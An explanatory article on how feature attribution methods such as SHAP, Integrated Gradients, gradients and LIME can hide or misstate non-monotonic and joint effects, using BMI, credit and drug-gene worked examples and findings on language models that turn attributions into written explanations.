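# How feature attributions can hide or misstate non-monotonic and joint effects

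## What do feature attributions report, and what are non-monotonic and joint effects?

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a statistical model by giving each input a number, its share in that prediction. Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict the risk of dying within five years, and gives an underweight patient and an obese patient the attributions for their own predictions. Both read that their body-mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) raised their predicted risk by the same amount. Both attributions can be correct. But if the model's predicted risk is lowest somewhere in the middle of the BMI range, the underweight patient would lower their predicted risk by gaining weight and the obese patient by losing weight, and the attributions don't show this difference.

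Attributions of this kind are widely used. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) lists applications in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert et al., 2022) traces part of the demand to regulation, including the US rule that lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit.

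### Models and their scores

A model is a function f that takes a list of features x = (x₁, …, x_d), such as age, BMI and number of missed payments, and returns a number. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as applicants who will repay and those who will default. Most classifiers first compute a score for a class and then compare it with a cut-off. Attributions usually explain the score, which may be a probability p or its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below and positive above. The same change in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. One extra unit raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 5% only to about 12.5%.

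The same model can have several explanations, depending on the scale of the output. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares them for credit-risk models. A feature's score depends on its own coefficient, value and mean when the output is log-odds, and also on the values of the other features when the output is a probability or a yes/no decision. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret if its scale isn't given.

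### Four ways to score a feature

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope of the output in one feature at the person's own values:

gradientᵢ(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

The gradient for feature i measures how fast the prediction would change if that feature rose by a tiny amount and the rest stayed fixed. Because it describes the slope at only one point, it can miss the effect of larger changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

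Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The result is the part of the difference between the two predictions that comes from changes in feature i as all the features move together from their baseline values to their actual ones. In the flat-topped example, with a baseline of 0, the feature now gets the full difference of 1.

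Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Chen and colleagues explain them with a company whose profit v(S) depends on which set S of employees comes to work. Let the employees arrive one at a time, note how much profit rises as each one walks in, and average that rise over every possible order of arrival. With features in place of employees, and d features in all, the formula is

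φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in the prediction, over all orders, when feature i joins the features already present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on this formula.

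LIME works by imitation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many altered copies z of the input, run the model on each, and fit a simple model g that makes the following sum small while staying short enough to read:

Σ over z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between a copy and the original. Closer copies get more weight, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The attributions are the coefficients of g, the linear rule that best matches the model around this one case. In the original work on text and images, the copies have some words deleted or some patches greyed out, so each coefficient applies to the presence of a word or patch. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that when a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no linear rule that describes it faithfully, and they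 suggest showing users how well the rule fits.

### Baselines and absent features

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values need a baseline to compare the prediction with. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this by arguing that people assign blame in a similar way, by imagining the cause absent and considering what would have been different. For an image classifier, they use a black image as the neutral baseline.

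Tabular data, such as records of patients or borrowers, has no obvious baseline like the black image used for pictures. With a baseline of all zeros, attributions can depend on how the data are coded, as Chen and colleagues show using a linear model with height, weight and gender as features. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 and the coefficients are changed to keep every prediction the same. Using population means as the baseline removes this problem, but the reference person is then half male and half female. Sometimes the purpose of the explanation suggests a baseline. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proposes that for a refused loan applicant, the baseline could share the applicant's age and other fixed traits, so that the whole difference in the prediction is attributed to things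 the applicant can change.

Shapley values raise a further difficulty. They need v(S), the prediction when only the features in S are present, and most models will not run with blanks. One can fill the blanks from a single baseline input, which gives baseline Shapley values. More often the baseline is a whole population, and then there are two ways to fill them:

- independent replacement, v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], which draws the absent features from the population without regard to the present ones;
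- conditioning, v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], which draws them only from people who share the present values.

Independent replacement and conditioning agree when the features are statistically independent, which real features seldom are. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a model that ignores its second feature, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they always match. For the input (1, 1), the model predicts 1, which is ½ above the average prediction. Independent replacement attributes the whole ½ to the first feature. Conditioning attributes ¼ to each, because knowing the second feature's value reveals the first's.

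Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditioning and used independent replacement as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think independent replacement should be the definition instead, because an explanation of a model should assign zero attribution to an input the model does not use. The question is still open. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats conditioning as the standard and does not pursue the alternative.

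In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between independent replacement and conditioning depends on the use, and they ran an experiment to support each. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set up to ten of them to their means in that order. The ranking from independent replacement cut the predicted log-odds of default much faster than the ranking from conditioning. This is unsurprising, because in a linear model the independent-replacement attribution equals the drop produced by setting the feature to its mean. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditioning recovered more of the true genes, since it spreads credit over genes that vary together.

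Independent replacement seems the better choice for questions about what a model does. However, it runs the model on combinations of values that no real person has, such as a very high BMI with a very small waist, and the model may give odd outputs for them.

### Completeness and linearity

Later arguments rely on a property called completeness. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. Integrated Gradients has this property by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Shapley values have it because, whatever order the features are added in, the changes in the prediction add up to the difference between the prediction with all features and the prediction with none. Completeness is useful when the size of the output matters, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a model that estimates insurance premiums. Gradients lack the property,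 and LIME does not guarantee it.

Linearity, in the form Bilodeau and colleagues use, concerns models whose parts add up. If f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … , then the attribution of each feature is what it would be if its own part were the entire model. For SHAP with independent replacement this means

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[ fᵢ(Xᵢ) ]

and for Integrated Gradients the last term becomes fᵢ(x′ᵢ), the part's value at the baseline. Under conditioning the property can fail, as Sundararajan and Najmi show, because a feature's score then also reflects what it reveals about the others.

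The formula explains the two patients' attributions. It compares the height of the BMI curve at the patient's own value with the curve's average height, so the result does not depend on whether the curve is rising or falling at that value.

### A linear example

A lender scores the risk of default as 2 × missed payments + 1 × inquiries, and a higher score means more risk. An inquiry is a lender's request to see the applicant's credit report. The population means are 1 missed payment and 2 inquiries, so the baseline score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. An applicant with 3 missed payments and 2 inquiries scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8.

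For a linear model with independent replacement, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Missed payments get 2 × (3 − 1) = +4 and inquiries get 1 × (2 − 2) = 0, which together account for the difference between the mean prediction of 4 and this prediction of 8. Lundberg and Lee state the formula but print the model's intercept as the starting value. The scores add up to the prediction only if the starting value is the mean prediction.

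Inquiries get an attribution of zero, even though one more inquiry would raise the model's score to 9. The zero is correct because, as Janzing and colleagues say of such a case, a value equal to its mean plainly contributes nothing to the deviation from the mean. A reader who knows that the model is linear can recover the coefficient for missed payments by dividing their attribution of +4 by their distance of 2 from the mean. The same method can't recover the coefficient for inquiries, because both their attribution and their distance from the mean are zero.

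Conditioning changes the attributions again. Suppose that each extra missed payment goes with half an extra inquiry on average, and that people with 2 inquiries have 1 missed payment on average. People with 3 missed payments would then have, on average, 3 inquiries, for a score of 9. Averaging over the two orders gives +4.5 to missed payments and −0.5 to inquiries. The applicant has fewer inquiries than is average for someone with her missed payments, so her inquiries count in her favour, even though every inquiry makes the model's score worse.

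| Method | Missed payments | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, independent replacement | +4 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline at the means | +4 | 0 |
| SHAP, conditioning | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| LIME, fitted to the raw values without a penalty | 2 | 1 |

All five rows are correct for the same applicant and model. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They ask researchers to report the baseline and the treatment of absent features along with the scores.

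### Effects that change direction or depend on other features

In the lender's formula, each missed payment adds 2 for every applicant, no matter how many payments she has already missed. Models that learn from data are often less regular, in two ways.

A feature has a non-monotonic effect if raising it sometimes raises and sometimes lowers the output while the other features stay fixed. For example, predicted health risk can fall as BMI rises out of the underweight range, then climb again towards obesity. Credit utilisation, the percentage of available credit that a person is using, also has a non-monotonic effect on FICO scores, which most US lenders consult and which are higher for lower-risk borrowers. On its consumer site, myFICO, FICO advises that lower utilisation is generally better and that below 10% is good, but that 0% can keep a person from the maximum points because it gives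 less information about how they handle credit. The score therefore rises slightly as utilisation increases from 0%, then falls.

A joint effect, or interaction, occurs when the size or direction of one feature's effect depends on the value of another. Suppose that in a health model, raising systolic blood pressure from 120 to 160 adds 0.2 to the score of a 40-year-old and 0.6 to the score of a 70-year-old. The 0.4 difference between these increases is due to age and blood pressure together. If every change in blood pressure had the same effect at all ages, the two features would act separately. Similarly, a credit model might penalise high credit utilisation more heavily in applicants who have recently missed a payment. myFICO says more generally that the impact of utilisation varies with a number of factors.

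A model can have either kind of effect without the other. The non-monotonic BMI curve can be a separate term in an additive model, and the joint effect of blood pressure and age above still has higher blood pressure raising the prediction at both ages. Joint effects also depend on the scale. A model that is purely additive in log-odds still has joint effects in probability, because adding one unit of log-odds raises a 50% probability to 73% but a 5% probability only to 12.5%.

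### Credit, response and cause

Readers of attributions tend to confuse three questions. One is how to divide credit for a single prediction, given a baseline. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are designed to answer that question, and attributions of +4 and 0 are a sound answer for the loan applicant.

Another question is how the model's output would change if one feature of a given input went up or down and the rest stayed fixed. This is the local response. For the applicant it is 2 points per missed payment and 1 per inquiry, so even the feature with zero attribution has a nonzero response. Bilodeau and colleagues stress that a positive attribution does not in general mean that raising the feature will raise the output, and that a zero does not mean the output will stay the same. They also prove a much stronger result about what such scores can reveal. Everyday advice often ignores the distinction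 between attribution and response. FICO (2026), in its answers to frequently asked questions, ranks the "score factors" that accompany a credit score by how much each affected the score, then adds that "addressing these factors can benefit the score". That may well be good advice for most people, but it is a claim about response, which a ranking by past effect does not establish.

The third question is what causes illness or default in the world. Janzing and colleagues separate it from questions about the model by distinguishing a person's true features from the values that go into the algorithm. Changing an input changes the output because the program computes one from the other, but whether changing the person would change what happens to them is a question for medicine or economics. For example, Chen and colleagues trained a linear mortality model on US health-survey data from 25,535 people,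 with age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference as its features. The model predicted *lower* mortality for people with higher blood pressure and larger waists, other inputs being equal. Attributions that report this are accurate about the model, and so is the response one would compute from it, but neither is evidence that raising a patient's blood pressure would lower their risk of death.

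## What does an attribution say when a feature's effect rises and then falls?

In the earlier clinic example, underweight and obese patients received the same attribution for BMI. Suppose the clinic's model adds 0.01 × (BMI − 25)² to each patient's risk score, whatever the patient's other features, and that BMIs of 17, 21, 25, 29 and 33 are equally common among the patients. This curve falls until a BMI of 25 and rises after it. An effect that rises and then falls is the same curve with its sign reversed.

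The average contribution is (0.64 + 0.16 + 0 + 0.16 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.32. Because the score is a sum of separate parts, SHAP with independent replacement gives each patient an attribution equal to their own contribution minus this average. The slope of the curve is 0.02 × (BMI − 25) per unit of BMI.

| BMI | Contribution to score | Slope per unit | SHAP | Integrated Gradients from 17 | Integrated Gradients from 25 |
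|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.64 | −0.16 | +0.32 | 0 | +0.64 |
| 21 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.48 | +0.16 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.64 | 0 |
| 29 | 0.16 | +0.08 | −0.16 | −0.48 | +0.16 |
| 33 | 0.64 | +0.16 | +0.32 | 0 | +0.64 |

### Height and slope

The patients with BMIs of 17 and 33 both get a SHAP value of +0.32. One more unit of BMI would lower the first patient's score by 0.15 and raise the second's by 0.17, so lowering their scores would take opposite changes in BMI.

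The patient with a BMI of 29 gets an attribution of −0.16 because this patient's BMI adds less to the score than the average patient's does. The minus sign doesn't mean that extra weight protects this patient, since gaining one BMI unit would raise the score by 0.09 and getting down to 25 would lower it by 0.16.

The attribution is zero at BMIs of about 19.3 and 30.7, where the curve crosses its average. The slopes there are about −0.11 and +0.11 per unit, steeper than at 21 or 29. At 25 the slope is zero, but the attribution is −0.32, as large in magnitude as any in the SHAP column.

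The sign of the SHAP value matches that of the slope for only two of the five patients, those at 21 and 33. A U-shaped curve passes through almost every height twice, once going down and once going up, so its height alone can't show its direction.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar gap between size and direction for 116 features taken from inside a language model. The experiment changed these features artificially and compared the response with several attributions. For a linear classifier, the size of the SHAP values correlated modestly with the size of the response (0.26), but the signed values barely correlated with its direction (−0.05). The classifier's weights, which are slopes, correlated better with the direction (0.41).

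### How the baseline changes the sign

The slopes that Integrated Gradients adds up can cancel. Between a baseline BMI of 17 and a patient's BMI of 33, they contribute −0.64 as the curve falls to its lowest point at 25 and +0.64 as it rises again. The patient at 33 therefore gets an attribution of exactly zero, even though that BMI is tied for the worst in the clinic. None of the five patients gets a positive attribution with a baseline of 17, and nobody can get a negative one with a baseline of 25. For example, the patient at 29 gets −0.48 with a baseline of 17 and +0.16 with a baseline of 25.

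Bilodeau and colleagues note that using a single baseline usually means setting every feature to zero. No person can have a BMI of zero, but the formula gives it a contribution of 6.25, so all five patients would get large negative attributions, between −5.61 and −6.25. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the baseline from zero to the mean reversed the sign of most features' attributions for the same model and input.

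When an effect isn't a straight line, "compared with the average patient" can mean compared with a patient of average BMI or compared with the average contribution across patients. These were the same in the loan applicant's linear model, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients from the means agreed. Here, an average BMI contributes 0, while the average contribution is 0.32. The two methods therefore differ by 0.32 for every patient, and they give opposite signs at BMIs of 21 and 29.

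In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a neural network on simulated data in which one feature, spread evenly between −1 and 2, entered as its square. If the network had learned the formula perfectly, a feature value of 0.7 would get an attribution of +0.49 with a baseline of zero and +0.24 with a baseline at the feature's mean. SHAP would give it −0.51, because the feature's square averages 1. They conclude that attribution methods disagree mainly because they measure effects against different references, and much less because some methods are better than others.

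The choice of reference also matters when a measurement is missing. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied models that predict whether people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Kamalov hid up to four costly kinds of test, such as brain scans, from the models. One version filled in the hidden results with average values. The hidden tests got zero attribution when the reference used the same averages, but 17.8% of the total when the reference was a sample of real participants, even though the model had no results for those tests. Similarly, if the clinic in the BMI example fills in a missing BMI with 25, SHAP still gives BMI an attribution of −0.32.

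One group of methods, which *FRInGe* (2026) reviews, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines to make the choice of baseline less arbitrary. In the BMI example, averaging over the five BMIs gives the SHAP values. For the patient at 29, the result is (−0.48 + 0 + 0.16 + 0 − 0.48) / 5 = −0.16. Averaging makes attributions steadier, but it also changes what they explain. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which concerns bank stress tests, points out that when two forecast runs are compared, using a broader set of reference runs makes the attributions explain the gap to an expected forecast instead of the gap between the two runs.

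*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends a baseline that lies within the data and on the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one class to the other. In simulated images, such a baseline made every attribution positive, while a random one gave mixed signs. Suppose the clinic flags patients whose BMI contributes more than 0.16, which puts the boundary at 21 and 29. With either boundary point as the baseline, the patients at 17 and 33 both get +0.48. The plus sign now reliably means that a patient is flagged, but it doesn't show whether a higher or lower BMI would bring the patient back across the boundary.

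Sarpong and Commey argue that none of this is a fault in itself, as long as researchers state their baseline and don't present one result as the canonical explanation. That seems right, since every number in the table correctly describes a comparison. The same patient can get both −0.48 and +0.16 without contradiction because the two values use different baselines, just as someone can be shorter than their brother and taller than their sister.

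One can also choose the baseline to match a decision. If the patient with a BMI of 33 is thinking of getting down to 29, a baseline of 29 gives an attribution of +0.48, which is how much the change would lower the score. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) uses pairwise comparisons of this kind to explain house prices, and checks whether the attributions have the expected direction: positive for floor area and quality grade, negative for traffic noise. Pairwise comparisons passed this check more often than the other methods for all three features. But the check only works for features with one expected direction, and BMI has two. With a baseline of 17, the attribution for the patient at 33 is zero again.

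### Attributions that depend on distant patients

SHAP's average of 0.32 depends on who is in the population. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* finds that a feature's Shapley value depends on the feature's variance as well as its mean. For the BMI curve, the average contribution is 0.01 times the variance as long as the mean BMI is 25. In a clinic where a third of patients have a BMI of 21, a third 25 and a third 29, the average contribution is only 0.107. The patient at 29 now gets +0.053 instead of −0.16, even though neither the patient nor the model has changed.

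Changing the model's output at BMIs far from the patient's can have a similar effect. Suppose a new version of the model adds 2.24 instead of 0.64 at a BMI of 17 and is otherwise identical. The average doubles to 0.64, so the obese patient's attribution drops from +0.32 to zero, although the model still adds the same amount for their BMI.

In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with simulated patients in three groups. In their first data set, the outcome for every group was X₁ + 0.2 X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are two physiological measurements. In the second, one large group followed a different formula, X₁ − 0.05 X₁X₂. They explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of another group, whose formula hadn't changed. SHAP's attribution for X₂ changed from positive in the first data set to negative in the second, while LIME's attributions stayed about the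 same. The results were similar for trained neural networks and for programs that computed the formulas exactly, so errors in training don't explain them.

Gajewski and colleagues call this dependence on the population an inherent flaw of SHAP. It is a flaw for a patient who wants to know their own options, but not when SHAP is used to compare a patient with the population. That comparison has to change when the population does, just as a child's height percentile would change if the other children grew.

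### Gradients and LIME

Gradients and LIME describe the model near the patient, so distant patients affect them much less. In the example, the gradients are the slopes in the table, and their signs are right for small changes but not always for large ones. At 17 the slope is −0.16 per unit. Extending that slope over a gain of 16 units gives a 2.56 drop in the score, but the actual change is zero.

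For this curve, LIME's coefficient equals the slope at the patient's BMI if LIME draws its altered copies evenly on both sides of the patient, however widely they spread. For the patient at 25, the coefficient is zero because the rises on either side cancel out. LIME therefore attributes no effect to BMI at the one point where both raising and lowering it make the score worse.

A measure of fit would reveal the problem. If the weighted copies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 units, the fitted line accounts for two thirds of the variation in the model's output around 29, but none of it around 25. This is a good reason to show users how well the line fits, as Ribeiro and colleagues advise. A coefficient of zero means that the feature has little effect nearby if the fit is good, but may hide a turning point if the fit is poor.

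LIME's kernel width also matters if the copies come from the whole clinic. When the kernel is wide enough to give all five BMIs nearly equal weight, the fitted line is almost flat for every patient, including the one with a BMI of 33.

LIME can also credit the wrong feature near a sharp bend. Gajewski and colleagues tested the function |X₁ + X₂| with a third feature that had no effect. Close to the bend, LIME gave that feature a substantial attribution, while SHAP gave it almost none. An exact fit to evenly spread copies of the input would have given it a coefficient of zero, so the error probably comes from fitting a line to a limited sample that no line fits well.

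Their own method, VARSHAP, makes small random changes around the patient and measures how much less the output varies when a feature stays fixed. Its attributions, like LIME's, barely changed when the distant group changed. But VARSHAP is designed to treat rises and falls in the output alike, so the patients at 17 and 33 would again get identical attributions.

### Averages over many people

Developers often summarise attributions over a data set. The simplest summary, the signed mean, is useless for SHAP values. In the example it is 0, as it would be for any feature of an additive model, because SHAP measures each contribution relative to that feature's average contribution.

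The usual summary is the mean absolute value, which is 1.28 / 5 = 0.256 for BMI. It shows that BMI matters to the model, but not how. The correlation between BMI and its attribution, which one might use to find a direction, is also 0 because the falling half of the curve cancels the rising half.

Real populations are seldom this balanced, and an imbalance can make the correlation more misleading. Without the patients whose BMI is 17, the correlation is 0.75. A developer could truthfully report that higher BMI tends to go with higher attributions in this clinic, but a patient with a BMI of 21 who relied on that report would wrongly expect their score to rise if they gained weight, when it would actually fall.

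Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, use a squared effect like this one to prove that an important feature can have no overall linear direction. Its mean absolute SHAP value can be higher than another feature's even though its coefficient in the best linear summary of the model is zero. They suggest printing both numbers, along with a measure of how well the linear summary fits.

For example, the risk score might also rise by 0.01 per year of age, with ages 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 equally common at every BMI. Age would then have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.12, less than half that of BMI. The linear summary would have a positive coefficient for age and a zero coefficient for BMI, and it would account for only 22% of the variation in the score. BMI's high importance and zero coefficient, together with the poor fit, should make a developer suspicious, but a joint effect could also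 produce them, and they don't show that BMI's effect is U-shaped.

Developers still rely heavily on the mean absolute value. For the study *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington interviewed ten developers who had used such tools, and all ten used rankings based on this value. The researchers then examined two models of their own. One used US census records (the Adult data set) to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The other used NHANES, a US health survey, to predict the risk of death.

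In the census model, capital gains ranked third by mean absolute SHAP value but were among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean (0.43 against 0.73) but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by the mean but second by the range of their attributions, because a few people had extremely large losses. So a high mean can come from a small effect on many people or a large effect on a few.

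Seven of the developers then studied one of the models, first with the usual ranking and later with three more: by range, by range without outliers, and by how often a feature is in a person's top three. The extra rankings made them less sure of their first impressions and helped some look for bugs. One noticed diastolic blood pressures below 20, which are implausible. They also worried about how long it would take to compare so many rankings.

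Even all four rankings would be of limited help with a non-monotonic effect, because they use the attributions without the feature's values. Reordering the five BMI attributions so that they never fell as BMI rose would not change their mean, their range or their range without outliers.

### Plotting attributions against the feature

The direction reappears in a dependence plot, which plots each person's attribution against their value of the feature. The five points run from +0.32 at 17 down to −0.32 at 25 and back up to +0.32 at 33. They follow the model's own curve, moved down by 0.32. Differences between points therefore match differences in the model's score. From 33 to 29, for example, both the attribution and the score fall by 0.48.

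The best defence of SHAP against the complaint that it hides non-monotonic effects is that many people's attributions together contain the shape of the curve, even though a single attribution loses it. The shape can be recovered exactly here because BMI's effect doesn't depend on the other features. With joint effects, people with the same BMI can have different attributions, so the points spread out vertically. Partial dependence and similar curves show the shape more directly.

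A dependence plot is useful only if people read it. Okeson and colleagues gave their participants a dependence plot for every feature from the beginning, along with plots of how the attributions were distributed. The participants still based their first accounts of the model mostly on a few highly ranked features. The researchers point out that going through every plot is too much work when there are hundreds or thousands of features.

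A patient or loan applicant usually sees only an attribution score for their own case, not a plot of the feature's effect. An attribution of +0.32 at a BMI of 33 is consistent with the U-shaped curve, where losing one unit of BMI lowers the risk score by 0.15. It is also consistent with a straight line that rises by 0.04 per unit, or with a curve that has levelled off, where losing one unit changes nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is general.

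Knowing the average BMI doesn't solve the problem. In a linear model, dividing the attribution by the patient's difference from the average recovers the coefficient. Here, the same calculation gives 0.32 / 8 = +0.04 per unit for the patient at 33, which is too small but in the right direction. For the patient at 29 it gives −0.16 / 4 = −0.04, when the true slope is +0.08. The direction is also wrong for the patient at 21, and is right only for the two patients at the extremes.

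### Attributions in words

Many systems now pass the attributions to a language model, which writes a short explanation for the patient or applicant. The language model typically receives each feature's value, its attribution and the average value, so it has the same incomplete information as the careful reader. Its explanation can also reflect prior assumptions about which way an effect should go.

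*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) introduces an automatic check for such texts. A second language model extracts the direction, rank and value that the text gives for each feature, and a program compares them with the SHAP table. The four language models tested gave the correct direction for at least 96% of features. When the researchers reversed the signs in the tables given to the models, the texts still gave the original direction for 15% to 31% of features, depending on the model, apparently because that direction was more plausible.

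Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found the same tendency with unaltered tables. They had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. The share of correctly stated directions ranged from 71% for GPT-4o mini to 98.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 86% of the errors, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them.

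The clearest case was work experience in a model that predicted which employees would leave. Having 1 to 5 years of experience was always favourable, but GPT-4o mini described it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment. More women than men had 1 to 5 years of experience, so the texts gave the right direction for the most important feature to only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. A language model that treats more of something as always better or always worse would make the same kind of mistake with BMI.

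These errors are largely avoidable. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) started from drafts with 95.8% of directions correct and had a checker report errors to the writer for revision. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both writer and checker, all the directions were correct after two rounds. Stronger models may not need a checker. In Kamalov's dementia study, three small open Qwen2.5 models stated 86% to 88% of directions correctly on average, depending on the prompt, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 stated at least 99.9% correctly.

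All of these checks compare the text with the attribution table. The sentence "your BMI of 29 lowered your predicted risk" would pass, but a patient could still conclude from it that there is no reason to lose weight. Kamalov also tested statements about how the model would respond to new information, namely whether obtaining a missing test would move the predicted probability by at least 10 percentage points. Kamalov checked these statements by restoring the hidden test result and running the model again.

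Sonnet 5.5, which almost never misstated an attribution, was right in only 17% of these claims with an open-ended prompt, and in 6% when the prompt also named the missing tests. The question was harder because the language model couldn't know the missing result. A template with a field for each missing test raised accuracy to 82%, but always answering "no" would have done about as well, since across all the prompts restoring the test moved the prediction that far for only 17% of the claims. Accuracy reached 99.9% when a checker checked each claim by rerunning the prediction model and sent the wrong ones back for correction.

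## How are effects that depend on several features divided into single scores?

A developer could recover the BMI curve from many patients' attributions because BMI had the same effect on everyone. Now suppose a drug helps some patients and harms others. A model computes a risk score f = a × b, where a is 1 if the patient takes the drug and −1 if not, and b is 1 if the patient carries a certain gene variant and −1 if not. Taking the drug raises the score from −1 to 1 for carriers and lowers it from 1 to −1 for everyone else. Half the patients take the drug, half carry the variant, and the two are unrelated.

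The SHAP calculation for a carrier who takes the drug starts from the average score, which is 0. If only the drug is known, the average is still 0, because half the patients on the drug are carriers with a score of 1 and half are non-carriers with a score of −1. The average is also 0 if only the variant is known. Once both are known, the score is 1.

The drug and the variant can be added in either order. The first one added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each feature's average over the two orders is (0 + 1) / 2 = +0.5. For a non-carrier on the drug, the second contributes −1, so each feature gets −0.5.

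| Drug (a) | Variant (b) | Score | SHAP for drug | SHAP for variant | Change in score if a flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +2 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +2 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 |

Taking the drug gets an attribution of +0.5 in one patient and −0.5 in another. In both cases, stopping the drug would change the score by 2, four times the size of the attribution. Changing both drug use and carrier status would leave the score the same, since a non-carrier off the drug has the same score as a carrier on it.

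Averaging over patients hides the effect completely, because the drug's mean attribution is 0 both among those who take it and among those who don't. In an early study of this problem, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018), Tan, Hooker and colleagues trained a neural network on a formula that included a product of two features, both spread evenly between −1 and 1. The curves that several methods produced for those two features looked as they would have without the product.

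With a single baseline, the scores depend on whom the patient is compared with. Compared with a non-carrier on the drug, the carrier's variant gets +2 and the drug gets 0. Compared with a carrier off the drug, the drug gets +2 and the variant gets 0. Compared with a non-carrier off the drug, both get 0, because each feature lowers the model's output by 2 if it changes first and raises it by 2 if it changes second. Averaging over all four kinds of patient, including the carrier on the drug, gives +0.5 each, as before. Sarpong and Commey find the same dependence for Integrated Gradients. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the second feature the full 1.

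### Halves, thirds and smaller shares

The equal split follows from averaging over the orders. Write v(a) for the prediction when only a is known, v(a, b) when both are known, and v(∅) when neither is. Feature a contributes v(a) − v(∅) if it arrives first and v(a, b) − v(b) if it arrives second, so

φₐ = ½ [v(a) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(a, b) − v(b)]

which can be rearranged as

φₐ = [v(a) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅)]

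The first term is what a contributes alone. The bracket after the ½ is the joint part, meaning what the two features add together beyond what they add separately. The formula for b has the same joint part, so each feature gets half of it.

The earlier example of age and blood pressure has both kinds of part, since raising systolic pressure from 120 to 160 added 0.2 at age 40 and 0.6 at age 70. Suppose also that at a pressure of 120, a 70-year-old scores 0.5 more than a 40-year-old. A 70-year-old with a pressure of 160 then scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 above a baseline of age 40 and pressure 120. Pressure alone contributes 0.2 and age alone 0.5, which leaves a joint part of 0.4. Splitting the joint part equally gives blood pressure 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and age 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

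The attributions add up to the right total, but blood pressure's 0.4 doesn't match its effect at either age. For this patient, lowering blood pressure to 120 would lower the score by 0.6. A different model that adds 0.4 for the higher pressure at any age and 0.7 for the higher age at any pressure would produce the same attributions. In that model, lowering blood pressure to 120 would lower the score by only 0.4. The patient can't tell from the two attributions which model the clinic uses.

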